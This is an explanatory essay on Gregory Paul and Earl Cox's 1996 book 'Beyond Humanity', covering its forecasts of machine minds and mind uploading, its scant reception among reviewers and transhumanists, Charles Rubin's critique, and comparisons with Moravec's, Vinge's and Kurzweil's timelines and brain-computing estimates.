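# "Beyond Humanity" (1996) by Gregory Paul and Earl Cox: Its Reception, and Its Forecasts beside Those of Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

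## What did "Beyond Humanity" forecast, and for whom was it written?

*Beyond Humanity: CyberEvolution and Future Minds* is a 1996 popular science book by Gregory S. Paul, a palaeontologist, and Earl D. Cox, an artificial intelligence consultant. They forecast that machine minds would overtake and replace human minds, and they welcomed this. They also thought people could outlive their bodies by moving their minds into computers.

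Charles River Media of Rockland, Massachusetts, published *Beyond Humanity* as a $20.95 paperback in the autumn of 1996. The exact day is uncertain, since the bookseller Booktopia lists 1 October and Books.org lists 15 October. The Books.org blurb still ends with "Pub: 3/96", so the publisher may have planned a March release and been delayed. According to its library record, the book has 487 pages, eleven of them bibliography.

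*Beyond Humanity* lists Paul as its first author, though people often call it Cox's book. Paul was a scientist and illustrator who had written *Predatory Dinosaurs of the World*, and the makers of the film *Jurassic Park* used his artwork. Cox ran a firm called the Metus Systems Group and advised clients such as Motorola and the US Federal Aviation Administration. In his author profile, *Earl Cox*, he lists fuzzy logic (programming with degrees of truth instead of plain true and false) and genetic algorithms (breeding better solutions by mutation and selection) among his specialities. Paul presumably contributed the evolutionary side of the argument and Cox the computing side, which is roughly how their publisher described the partnership.

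The description comes from a press release of 12 November 1996, which a subscriber forwarded to an email list of technology enthusiasts the same day (Enigl, *Reverse Engineering of God*, 1996). Most of the release is Charles River Media's sales copy, but it also includes a passage from the book's first chapter. Charles Rubin quotes two more passages in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003), a hostile essay in The New Atlantis. The three passages outline the argument in Paul and Cox's own words.

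### The argument

Paul and Cox started from the claim, in chapter 1, "Down the Yellow Brick Road", that human thought is "exclusively natural and physical in origin and nature". On this view there is no soul, and nothing in the mind is permanently beyond the reach of science. In the next sentence they claimed that the mind's basic processes are ultimately knowable and that people can copy them "for the purposes of personal immortality".

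Each step in that sentence needs its own support. A physical thing can be too complicated for anyone to understand, and engineers can understand a thing but lack the means to build it. Paul and Cox cover both gaps with the word "ultimately", which allows as much time as the work takes. Time doesn't help with the last step, from copying a mind to saving a person, because a perfect copy of a woman's mind might sincerely believe that it is her even though she has died. To get from replication to immortality, a writer has to hold that a person *is* the pattern of activity in the brain, so that preserving the pattern preserves the person. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this in 1988, and Paul and Cox's conclusion depends on something like it.

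The transfer is usually called uploading. John Filiss, in *Pattern Identity*, an essay in The Anarchist Library, defines uploading as moving consciousness and memory from organic tissue to an artificial copy, and notes that some people call it downloading. Charles River Media used the latter term in its release, which anticipated brains "down loaded into receptacles".

Paul and Cox expected combined progress in computing power, neuroscience and nanotechnology (building machines and materials at the scale of atoms and molecules) to make this possible. They wrote that these fields were advancing so fast that together they would bring "the most significant evolutionary developments since the origin of life itself".

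The chapter 1 passage does not explain what each field contributes. Rubin gives a fuller argument, which he attributes to Paul and Cox, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a group. He is a critic and blends several writers, so some steps may not appear in this book. In his outline, evolution has produced organised systems at an increasing pace since the Big Bang, and computing has become faster and cheaper since the first mechanical calculators. The brain has an enormous but finite number of connections and obeys the laws of physics, so computers will match its capacity before long. Once a machine responds to the world just as a person would, we should call it intelligent. We would also have as much reason to call it conscious as we have to call our neighbours conscious, since we can judge them only by their outward behaviour too. Meanwhile, brain imaging will map individual minds synapse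 by synapse, so that engineers can duplicate them in hardware and software. The resulting intelligences will use nanotechnology to rebuild the world atom by atom.

In that story, engineers might design a machine mind or copy one from a living brain. A designed mind would compete with people, while copying would let a person survive as a machine. But copying demands far more from neuroscience. If computing advances faster than brain science, people will face machine competitors before they can copy their own minds, if they ever can. Paul and Cox's happy ending therefore requires the three fields to advance at roughly the same pace.

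Paul and Cox expected competition and described it as a biologist would. Humans, they wrote, will find their niche "crowded out by a better and more competitive organism". To a palaeontologist this is an ordinary event, since most species in the fossil record are extinct. They denied that it would be the end of humanity, saying it would end "only its physical existence as a biological life form". They pictured the present as "a strange, waking dream", a short interval between the long age of low-tech humanity and an age in which people have left the human condition behind.

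Why welcome it? Their answer, in the other passage that Rubin quotes, is blunt: "First we suffer, then we die. This is the great human dilemma." If suffering and death come from having a body, then losing the body looks like a cure. (Rubin called people who argue this way "extinctionists".)

Paul was still defending the book's thesis in 2015, when the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. *What Will AI's Think About Old-Fashioned Human Minds?* (Paul, 2015) started from the same premise, that conscious minds follow the laws of physics and can run on something other than brain tissue. He called *Homo sapiens* a badly designed species that damages its planet, and added that disease has killed about half of the roughly 100 billion children ever born. He argued that species come and go, and that ours has no special claim to protection if its successors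 can think and are aware of themselves. He did not expect the new minds to enslave anyone, because people are too inefficient to be worth exploiting. He advised people to upload their minds, which might also let the rest of the biosphere recover from us.

The essay is evidence of what Paul believed in 2015, which may differ in places from the 1996 text. It argues that nobody can stop the development of thinking machines, a point missing from the shorter quotations from the book. Paul wrote that no one could build a working aeroplane in 1901, when his grandmother was born, and that people now build them in garages. He expected thinking machines to go the same way, whatever laws governments pass. But he picked a technology that worked. Plenty of others didn't, or turned out far harder than their promoters hoped, and no one can tell beforehand whether uploading will be one of them. Paul partly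 concedes this, since he allows that the technology might never work, in which case there is nothing to worry about. His argument is then only that if people can build such minds, somebody will.

### How soon?

Charles River Media said in its release that the central event, the replacement of human intelligence by what it called cyber-intelligence, would "probably occur within the lifespan of many who are alive today". The other forecasts in the release and in Rubin's quotations have looser dates or none, and none includes a calendar year.

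| Forecast | Whose words | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-intelligence replaces human intelligence | The publisher, in the release that Enigl forwarded | Probably within the lifespan of many people alive in 1996 |
| Computing, neuroscience and nanotechnology together transform evolution | Paul and Cox, chapter 1 | The twenty-first century |
| Science copies minds and so offers personal immortality | Paul and Cox, chapter 1 | "Ultimately" |
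| A more competitive organism crowds humans out | Paul and Cox, as Rubin quotes them | No date |
| Human minds mingle directly inside computer systems ("the ultimate Internet") | The publisher, in the release | No date |

The lifespan forecast is so loose that any date up to about the 2070s would arguably satisfy it. Someone aged thirty in 1996 who lives to eighty dies in 2046, and a baby born in 1996 who lives to eighty dies in 2076. The wording is also the publisher's, and publicists like round claims, so it may be bolder or vaguer than Paul and Cox's own estimate. The summary does say "probably", though, which deserves some credit because sales copy doesn't usually hedge.

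Much of the period's confidence that such things could happen within a lifetime came from Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was growing exponentially. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) gives the resulting rule of thumb that computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years. Over fifty years, doubling every two years multiplies computing power about 34 million times, and doubling every eighteen months multiplies it about ten billion times. At these rates, computers seem able to match almost any estimate of what a brain can do within the lifetimes of people already born. But Paul and Cox also needed progress in understanding the brain and in knowing what to do with the chips, and Moore's law implies neither.

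In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already named the turning point the "Singularity", the moment when greater-than-human intelligence appears and we can no longer predict the future. Charles River Media didn't use the word in its release. It used the language of evolution instead, as the book's subtitle does.

### The readers

Charles River Media aimed the book at people browsing in ordinary bookshops. Its release suggested shelving the book under General Science, General Computing, Religion or AI. Religion is a surprising choice, but the publisher plainly thought it would sell. The release was headed "Cybernetics. And the Reverse Engineering of God" and promised a "realistic, often irreverent" look at religion's future. There is some logic to this, since Paul and Cox deny the soul but offer immortality by other means, which puts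 them in competition with the churches.

The publisher also placed the book "In the tradition of Future Shock and Silent Spring". This is standard sales talk about the book's ambition, but the comparison is rather odd given its content. Alvin Toffler warned in *Future Shock* (1970) about rapid change overwhelming people, and Rachel Carson warned in *Silent Spring* (1962) about the harm that pesticides do. Paul and Cox thought the change they described was, on the whole, good.

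Transhumanists, who are not mentioned in the release, were also likely readers. They hold that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of human life. The biologist Julian Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word "transhumanism", in 1957, and Bostrom quotes his definition, "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Unlike Huxley, Paul and Cox forecast that people would transcend themselves without remaining biologically human.

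By 1996 the most active transhumanist circle was the Extropians, named after "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians who wanted to get past the limits of nature and biology. The philosopher Max More and a friend had started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with a first print run of fifty copies. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, writes that it led to an email list in 1991, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. The magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved online in 1997.

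Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew some of the Extropians, wrote about them with both affection and alarm. In his account, their programme included making the human race obsolete through AI and robots, and moving human personalities into faster and more durable hardware. Those are the two halves of Paul and Cox's forecast. The Extropians also professed to avoid religion and dogma, so the book's irreverence would hardly have bothered them. Goertzel found that most were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government, but nothing in the release or the passages Rubin quotes commits Paul and Cox to that position.

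"Transhumanists as a rule tend to read a lot", Anders Sandberg wrote on the Transhuman Page's *Transhumanist Reading*, a long set of links to stories, reviews and other people's book lists. He called K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* the classic book on nanotechnology and also recommended Moravec's *Mind Children*. Much of the discussion happened by email, where subscribers shared what they had come across and argued about it.

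In August 1996 one of them, Sarah Marr, proposed a shared reading list covering subjects including neuroscience, life extension, philosophy, economics, genetics and fiction. A week later McFadzean (1996), in *>H book list* (">H" was shorthand for "transhuman"), replied by pointing to a list that another group, the Church of Virus, already kept, with sections on evolution, AI and artificial life. On 25 August Marr (1996), in *Transhuman and Extropian Reading List*, announced that the new list was online and thanked five contributors, including Sandberg and McFadzean. That was about five weeks before the earliest date that any bookseller gives for *Beyond Humanity*, a long book on AI, evolution and uploading that would have suited the list very well. The following July, Marr (1997), in *Recommended Books*, told subscribers that the list had entries for more than fifty authors and asked for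 more reviews.

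## How did reviewers and transhumanist readers respond?

Few people seem to have responded in writing to *Beyond Humanity*. One magazine reviewed it, a handful of people put it on reading lists or left it off, and one critic quoted it while arguing mainly against other writers.

The earliest praise came with the press release. The publisher, Charles River Media, quoted Lee Kent Hempfling, chief executive of Neutronics Technologies, who wrote that Paul and Cox had "captured the very essence of now-based potentials". Publishers collect such comments to sell books, so this one is poor evidence of what readers thought, though it suggests that the publisher had no better-known endorser to quote.

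Enigl forwarded the release to the Extropians' email list, without comment, about ten hours after AOL's news service had delivered it. Subscribers could have read sample chapters on the publisher's website. No reply has come to light. The next afternoon Burkhead (1996), in *God*, told another subscriber that he had found "the biggest sacred cow in the Extropian herd". Burkhead was probably not reacting to the release, although it was about the reverse engineering of God. He didn't mention the book, and he was answering a man who had wondered whether people might communicate with a being that created the universe.

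We can't infer much from the silence on the list. A press release posted without comment is easy to ignore, and some subscribers may have bought and read the book without telling anyone.

Tom Easton reviewed the book for the May 1997 issue of *Analog Science Fiction and Fact*. The online index Author Wars lists the review, but no copy of the text has turned up, so his verdict is unknown. His readers would have found the subject familiar. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces Moravec's first publication on mind uploading to the same magazine in 1978.

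Easton gave his general views two years later, in a review of Moravec's next book, *Robot*. Easton (1999) wrote in *The Reference Library* that Moravec's ideas were "not terribly strange" to someone who had grown up on science and science fiction. He listed nine objections to machine intelligence that Moravec tries to answer, among them that machines have no souls, can never be kind or original, and do only what people program them to do. Moravec did not always convince him, but Easton thought that nobody could do better while robotics was in its infancy, and that opponents who ruled out machine intelligence entirely were being just as unreasonable. He saw "an almost religious adherence" to belief on both sides and was "inclined to side with Moravec".

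So he presumably came to Paul and Cox's book with some sympathy for its thesis, though he may still have found the book badly argued or stale. He didn't mention Paul and Cox in 1999, when a comparison would have been natural. Perhaps their book had made little impression on him, or perhaps he had no room for it in a three-page column.

### The reading lists

In August 1997 *The Spike*, a book about the approaching Singularity by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, got the kind of attention on the Extropians' list that Paul and Cox might have hoped for. In *Review of "The Spike"*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), who later became known for his warnings about AI, called it a fine book, added "Wrong, of course", and went through his disagreements one by one. He complained that Broderick pretended to be shocked by ideas he had long since got used to, and sometimes let his own politics show. He also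 thought it a waste of time to describe life after the Singularity in human terms, partly because nobody could get it right, but mainly because people should leave that life to their future selves and work out how to get there. People had already asked him for half a dozen copies, but he couldn't find the book on sale in the United States.

Broderick had a big advantage, though. He subscribed to the list and wrote about its members. He spent several pages on Yudkowsky's ideas, including a proposal to tinker with children's brains that Broderick found horrifying, so Yudkowsky was reviewing a book that was partly about him. Paul and Cox had no known tie of this kind to the group. The comparison shows that subscribers would discuss a book about superhuman intelligence at length when they had a reason to pick it up, but not what they would have thought of *Beyond Humanity* if they had read it.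 Yudkowsky mentioned Moravec, Vinge and the journalist Ed Regis when discussing *The Spike*, but not Paul and Cox. It is unclear whether Broderick discussed them.

Max More appealed for reviewers that November, as *Extropy* was about to move from print to the web. *Book reviews wanted for Extropy Online* (More, 1997) listed nine books, not including *Beyond Humanity*, and offered to lend or buy copies for reviewers. Four were novels, but three others were close to Paul and Cox's subject: *The Spike*, George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines* and Bruce Mazlish's *The Fourth Discontinuity*, a history of how humans and machines evolved together. More also wanted reviews of two books by Bart Kosko, who, like Cox, worked on fuzzy systems.

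More may have left *Beyond Humanity* off his list because someone had already reviewed it or promised to, since he was listing only books that still needed a reviewer. He may also never have heard of it, and he invited subscribers to suggest other titles. About the only explanation we can rule out is that the book was too old, because the list includes Mazlish's, from 1993. The omission is therefore weak evidence that More knew the book and didn't think much of it. Moravec's *Mind Children* isn't among the nine titles either, and that doesn't mean the Extropians had no interest in Moravec.

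A month earlier, More had been choosing titles for a reading list to accompany the Extropian Principles, the group's statement of its beliefs. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Extropian Principles reading list*, quotes him as wanting it to be "select rather than comprehensive". More was unsure whether to include *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, *The Mind's I* or both as an introduction to AI. A list that short would have left out nearly every book on the subject.

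Anders Sandberg's omission of the book is slightly stronger evidence. On the Transhuman Page he collected books of transhumanist interest together with other people's reviews of them, so an existing review would have been a reason to include a book. He listed Moravec, Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, Gregory Stock's *Metaman* and Broderick's *The Spike*, but not Paul and Cox. *The Spike* dates from 1997, so he was still adding books after *Beyond Humanity* came out. But he called the page "just a small sample", and Kurzweil isn't on it either. He also linked to several longer lists, including the one Sarah Marr compiled from subscribers' suggestions, and *Beyond Humanity* may well be on one of those.

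Nanotechnology Now's *Extropian & Transhumanist Books*, last updated in 2015, includes *Beyond Humanity* without comment in a long general section. The compilers put *Mind Children* and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in a separate "starter" list for newcomers, so they evidently thought Paul and Cox's book relevant but not essential. This placement is the closest thing on record to a transhumanist judgement of the book.

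Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, listed the book on *The End of the World*, a web page about the danger that computer technology could destroy the world as we know it. He thought the threat was real but was optimistic about finding solutions. *Beyond Humanity* appears under "Suggestions I've received", along with Moravec's *Robot* and a note that he hadn't read any of these books yet. The note was still there in 2005 or later, since the page also includes an anthology from that year.

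The remaining evidence of readers' responses is slighter. The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity lists the book in its bibliography with the bookseller's blurb and no opinion of its own. On Open Library, one user has marked the book as read, two want to read it, and someone has given it five stars.

### Rubin's attack

The fullest response is Charles Rubin's essay in the first issue of The New Atlantis, in spring 2003, more than six years after the book came out. Rubin took one of his two epigraphs from Paul and Cox and later quoted their line about suffering and death, but he said almost nothing else about the book. Most of the essay's thirteen pages concern Moravec and Kurzweil. He called *Mind Children* perhaps the "ur-text" of transhumanism and discussed its proposals at length, including a bush-shaped robot with a trillion limbs.

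Rubin also treated one quotation unfairly. Paul and Cox had denied that humanity would end, saying that it would only lose its biological form. Rubin printed this denial in his epigraph, but a few paragraphs later he attributed to the extinctionists the claim that the "end of humanity … as a biological life form" is possible and even necessary. By cutting words from the quotation, he turned a denial into an assertion. He may have been right that the denial was false, but he needed to argue for that.

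Rubin asked whether anyone should want the extinctionists' future if it could be built. He declined to rely on technical obstacles to it, because that would mean betting that we know the limits of human ingenuity.

Rubin objected mainly to the word "we" in Kurzweil's claim that "we will be software", replying that there would be no "we" left. He argued that people's bodies are part of who they are, and that even within one life the self at sixteen differs from the self at forty-five, because longings and duties change as the body does. A machine self would differ far more. It would think much faster, forget nothing and perceive the world through other senses, so its talents and interests would change too. He compared its link to the original person with an adult's link to a baby in an old photograph, when the adult knows who the baby is only because other people have said so. If the link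 is so weak, nobody who longed for immortality will be there to enjoy it. The new beings might not even value immortality, since people want it because they are going to die.

Moravec held the opposite view, and Rubin quotes him: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." Paul and Cox's promise of immortality depends on a view like this, so Rubin's dispute with Moravec is also relevant to their book.

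### Is a person a pattern?

John Filiss, in his essay for The Anarchist Library, sets out Moravec's case from *Mind Children* before attacking it. Moravec's best argument is that a living body constantly replaces its matter, through eating, excreting and the death and growth of cells, yet the person carries on. It seems to follow that no particular collection of atoms makes someone who they are. Moravec also compared a person to a message. The sentence "I am not jelly" travels from his brain through a keyboard and much wiring into thousands of printed books, and he thought it most useful to say that there is still only one message.

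He also imagined how the transfer could be made. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and builds a simulation of it. The patient can press a button, as often as they like, to let the simulation take over from the living tissue. Once the patient is satisfied that they can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind is presumably in the computer.

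The argument from replaced matter works against anyone who thinks a person is a particular lump of flesh. It doesn't prove that the pattern is what counts, because, as Filiss points out, the pattern changes too. Someone who loses a thousand neurons is still the same person. Moravec could reply that a gradually changing pattern survives, with each stage growing out of the one before. That version fits ordinary life well, and it makes the slow surgery more believable than a scan that leaves the original brain intact. If a woman walks away from such a scan and breaks her leg, her copy feels nothing, so it is hard to maintain that the two are one person. Comparing a person to a message doesn't help here, since a message can't be hurt and has no stake in which of its copies someone burns.

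The surgeon's button is less reassuring than it looks, because the simulation sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue did. The patient would notice nothing whether they were moving into the machine or slowly dying, and in either case the upload would say afterwards that it had survived. Filiss concludes that no such experiment could confirm a transfer, and this seems right. But it counts equally against his own confidence that identity is "unique and inviolate", which he can't test either. He also objects that a different substance must have a different pattern. That is true at some level of detail, but nobody knows how much of the brain's detail a mind depends on.

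Rubin's examples support his argument less than he wanted. Nearly everyone believes that the baby in the photograph lived to become the adult, and that the sixteen-year-old survived to forty-five, so a person can evidently survive a great deal of change. An upload could also refuse the improvements and keep living at human speed in a simulated body, which would prevent most of the differences he described.

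Moravec doubted that a human mind in cyberspace could refuse to change. In a passage that Filiss quotes, he compared such a mind to someone in a deep-sea diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. He thought people in that position would be tempted to buy better mental programs from the AIs around them, until little of the original mind was left. Rubin found a similar admission in *Mind Children*, where Moravec wrote that "we must die bit by bit" to keep up with our competitors and called mind transfer a "temporary defense" against the worst of personal death.

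Paul and Cox face the same difficulty. They expected a more competitive organism to crowd humans out, and by their reasoning, moving a human mind into a computer would not be enough to protect it. Even if the pattern view is correct and the transfer works, the uploaded person must either fall behind or change until what they wanted to preserve is gone. This seems a more serious problem for the promise of immortality than whether a copy is really you.

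### Does evolution give people a reason to help?

Rubin also attacked the idea that evolution requires people to make way for machines. He argued that evolutionary theory describes what survives and doesn't oblige a species to help its successors. Even if machines were superior, people could at least make them prove it. He cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants destroy most of their machines to remain human. Moravec hoped the machines would treat us as their parents, but Rubin thought evolution gave us more reason to expect them to treat us as prey. He argued that human morality suits creatures with human natures, and that machines might have no use for it.

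This argument is convincing against anyone who thinks that we *ought* to give way. Smallpox would have had no claim on us even if it had been fitter than we are. The argument is much weaker against the prediction that machines *will* replace us, because no one has to want that outcome for it to happen. Companies and armies can each build better machines for their own purposes and together produce a world in which people no longer matter. Rubin himself listed commercial, military, medical and intellectual incentives for the work, and he saw little promise in trying to limit what computers can do.

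In the passages Rubin quotes, Paul and Cox use evolution to predict the change, but they welcome it because human beings suffer and die. In a separate reply to this, Rubin allowed that if human life were evil on balance, there might be a reason to end it, but we would still have no grounds for thinking that the machines' world would be better. He also doubted that everybody wants to escape the body. He retells a Jewish story in which a pious carter dies, God grants him his heart's desire, and he goes on being a carter in the next world. The story is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that all human wishes lead to the computer, but it answers Paul and Cox's complaint about death less well, since the carter does get to live again.

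Rubin returned to these questions in a later book, *Eclipse of Man*. *A review of Eclipse of Man*, in the Claremont Review of Books, illustrates the worry about identity with its own question of what would remain of birds if someone persuaded them to become aeroplanes.

### The book's place in later histories

Critics had been attacking similar ideas since the year *Beyond Humanity* came out, but they usually targeted people other than Paul and Cox. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the journalist Paulina Borsook debated More on *Wired*'s website in 1996 and accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. The following year, in *Escape Velocity*, Mark Dery mocked the "body-loathing" of the Extropians and others. Moravec was an easy target for such critics. Goertzel reports that when Dery said he wouldn't liken the people at the bottom of society to failed strains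 of reptile, Moravec answered, "But I would."

In *Teleportation, Cyborgs and the Posthuman Ideology* (2002), the Australian academic Mervyn Bendle objected to the transhumanist "we" a year before Rubin did, but for a different reason. He complained that More wrote as if for all humanity while speaking for a small, rich, well-equipped minority. People dying of AIDS without affordable treatment, or maimed by landmines, might see technology differently. The two objections don't fit together well, because if Rubin is right that uploading destroys the person, the poor lose nothing by being left out. Bendle discussed More and Kurzweil in detail but never mentioned Paul and Cox.

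Historians of the movement have also overlooked Paul and Cox. In his account of how transhumanists came to expect thinking machines, Bostrom names Marvin Minsky, Moravec, Kurzweil and himself as people who gave reasons to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI in the first half of this century. He cites the statistician I. J. Good and Vinge on the Singularity. Neither passage mentions Paul or Cox.

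More surprisingly, the religion scholar Robert Geraci neither discusses nor cites Paul and Cox in his work on "Apocalyptic AI". He uses the term for popular science books whose authors mostly reject God but promise escape from the body and eternal life in a machine. *Beyond Humanity* fits that description closely, and its publisher even suggested that shops shelve it under Religion. Geraci's principal texts are two books each by Moravec and Kurzweil, and he adds Minsky, Kevin Warwick, Hugo de Garis and David Levy as supporting authors.

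Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts, recruited through the website robots.net and elsewhere. Thirty per cent had read at least one book of this kind, and Moravec and Kurzweil were by far the most popular authors. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, he found that many of the older staff knew Moravec and that many had read *Mind Children*. Paul was a dinosaur specialist and Cox a business consultant, and neither had laboratory colleagues who might read *Beyond Humanity* out of curiosity about its authors.

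## How did its forecasts differ from those of Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil?

Before *Beyond Humanity*, Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and Vinge's Singularity essay (1993) had already forecast that machines would overtake people. Moravec's *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* followed in 1999. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil were usually more exact than Paul and Cox. All five writers expected something more intelligent than people to appear in the twenty-first century, but they disagreed about how and how soon this would happen, and what would happen to people afterwards.

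### Moravec's robots

Moravec opened *Mind Children* by predicting that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by 2038 (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). He had been making such forecasts since the 1970s, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how they changed. In 1974 he thought a crash programme costing a few billion dollars could reach the necessary computing power in about ten years. By the end of that decade he expected to need a supercomputer and twenty years. In *Mind Children* he expected a $10,000 machine to have enough power by about 2020 or 2030, and in *Robot* he expected the same of a $1,000 machine by about 2030.

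Moravec repeatedly pushed back his date for a machine that could imitate a person, but he also lowered its predicted price with every revision. The price mattered to him because he thought nobody would use an expensive machine for this purpose. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when millions of real people are available.

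Moravec expected robots to reach human intelligence in four generations of about a decade each, with each generation matching the brainpower of a more advanced animal. He gave this timetable in *The Age of Robots* (1993) and revised the computing figures in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) and *Rise of the Robots* (1999).

| Comparable animal | Decade, as planned in 1993 and 1994 | MIPS (1993) | MIPS (1994) | MIPS (1999) |
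|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Mouse | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Monkey | 2020–2030 | 1 million | 1 million | 5 million |
| Human | 2030–2040 | 3 million | 30 million | 100 million |

The lizard-like robots would do simple chores such as vacuuming and delivering packages, and could handle only situations their programs covered. Mouse-like robots would learn from reward and punishment, repeating actions that had finished a job quickly and avoiding those that had led to a collision. Monkey-like robots would rehearse a task in an internal simulation before trying it. Moravec suggested that if someone asked such a robot why there were candles on the table, it might reply that it had put them there because its owner liked candlelit dinners. Only the human-like robots would reason abstractly.

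Moravec put reasoning last, although he thought it was the easy part. In 1993, programs could already prove theorems and play grandmaster chess, but no robot could handle chess pieces as well as an ordinary person. He explained that our ancestors had spent hundreds of millions of years getting good at seeing and moving, and perhaps a hundred thousand on rational thought. He expected the AI industry to perfect reasoning separately while robots acquired a model of the world worth reasoning about.

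Moravec kept his end date at about 2040 although his computing requirement rose thirty-three-fold between 1993 and 1999. This does not necessarily mean he was protecting the date, because the increase is only about five doublings, and by then he believed computers were doubling in power every year. The 1993 figure was also too low by his own reckoning, since in the same paper he put the whole brain at ten trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS.

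Moravec (1998) doubted that the generations would be evenly spaced. In the preface to *Robot*, which he put online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he noted that evolution took 300 million years to get from insect-like complexity to something like a lizard, then another 150 million to reach a mouse, 70 million to reach a monkey and 50 million to reach a human. He judged his timetable "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

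### How much computing does a brain need?

Moravec's dates depend on how much computing a brain does. He took his estimate from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and he knew how many instructions a robot needed to do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The sum is therefore:

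1,000,000 points × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second = 1,000 MIPS

He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's ratio of brain size to retina size is less certain than the rest of his estimate. In the 1998 paper he described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which gives a volume of at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is therefore at least 30,000 times as large, but his ratio of 100,000 requires a retina well below that limit. In 1999 he counted only the retina's processing circuitry, at 0.02 grams, and got a ratio of 75,000, which he rounded up. In *Mind Children* he had compared numbers of neurons. With the 1998 paper's counts of 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, that method gives a ratio of 1,000 and a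 brain of only 1 million MIPS. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

These differences have relatively little effect on the forecast dates, because computing power grows by doubling. In 1999 the fastest desktop computers ran at about 1,000 MIPS, so they had to become 100,000 times as powerful to match the estimate for the brain. That takes 16.6 doublings, which would last about 17 years at 12 months each, until around 2016, or about 25 years at 18 months each, until around 2024. If the estimate for the brain is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the date moves by only seven to ten years.

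A large enough error in estimating the brain's computing power would still ruin the forecast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which might leave the computers of the day short by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or 33 to 50 years.

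Moravec's dates are later than his growth rate for the 1990s implies. He reported that computing power for a given price had doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. In *Rise of the Robots* he said that a typical personal computer had to become a million times more powerful, and that this would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace". A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, or 20 years at one a year. His robot timetable also implies slower growth, since going from 5,000 MIPS in 2010 to 100 million in 2040 requires one doubling about every 25 months. Perhaps he expected the growth of the 1990s to slow down, though in the 1998 paper he thought it might speed up.

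Moravec also had to explain why decades of faster computers had produced so little intelligence. He answered that AI researchers hadn't had the faster computers. General computing power grew a hundred-thousand-fold between 1960 and 1990, but funding shrank and researchers moved to cheaper machines, so their programs still ran at about 1 MIPS. Chess was an exception because companies lent their best hardware to it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, played with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He took this as support for the figure, since Kasparov might plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured how much Kasparov used, so the result is only weak confirmation.

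Even if the estimate is right, it is for imitating a brain's abilities, not for copying a particular brain. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons leaves each with 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed efficient programs that reproduce the overall effect of groups of about a thousand neurons. A neuron-by-neuron copy would need much more computing power, which is another reason machine competitors might arrive before uploading.

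### Vinge's runaway

Vinge accepted Moravec's hardware trend but used it to make a different forecast. He listed four ways superhuman intelligence might appear. Someone might build an intelligent computer, a large network and its users might "wake up" as a single mind, people might become so closely linked to their computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Having several routes makes the forecast more likely to be right, though all but the biological one depend on better hardware and could fail together. Vinge thought that improving human minds was probably easier than building artificial ones, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

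Vinge expected runaway progress to follow. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this even faster would speed up progress again, including progress in building better minds. Vinge credited the idea to I. J. Good, who had called it an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

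In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), and the debate then moved to the Extropians' email list for two weeks. Hanson reminded the list, in a message that Finney (1998) answered, that he and Max More had both disputed how fast the change would be.

Hanson argued that gains in intelligence don't necessarily speed up further gains. He said computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems had also become harder. This example is open to question, since by Moravec's figures the doubling time fell from two years to one while engineers were automating chip design. But Moravec was measuring computing power for the money, and he attributed some of the improvement to competition between companies.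 Hanson's general point still holds, because people usually make the easiest improvements first.

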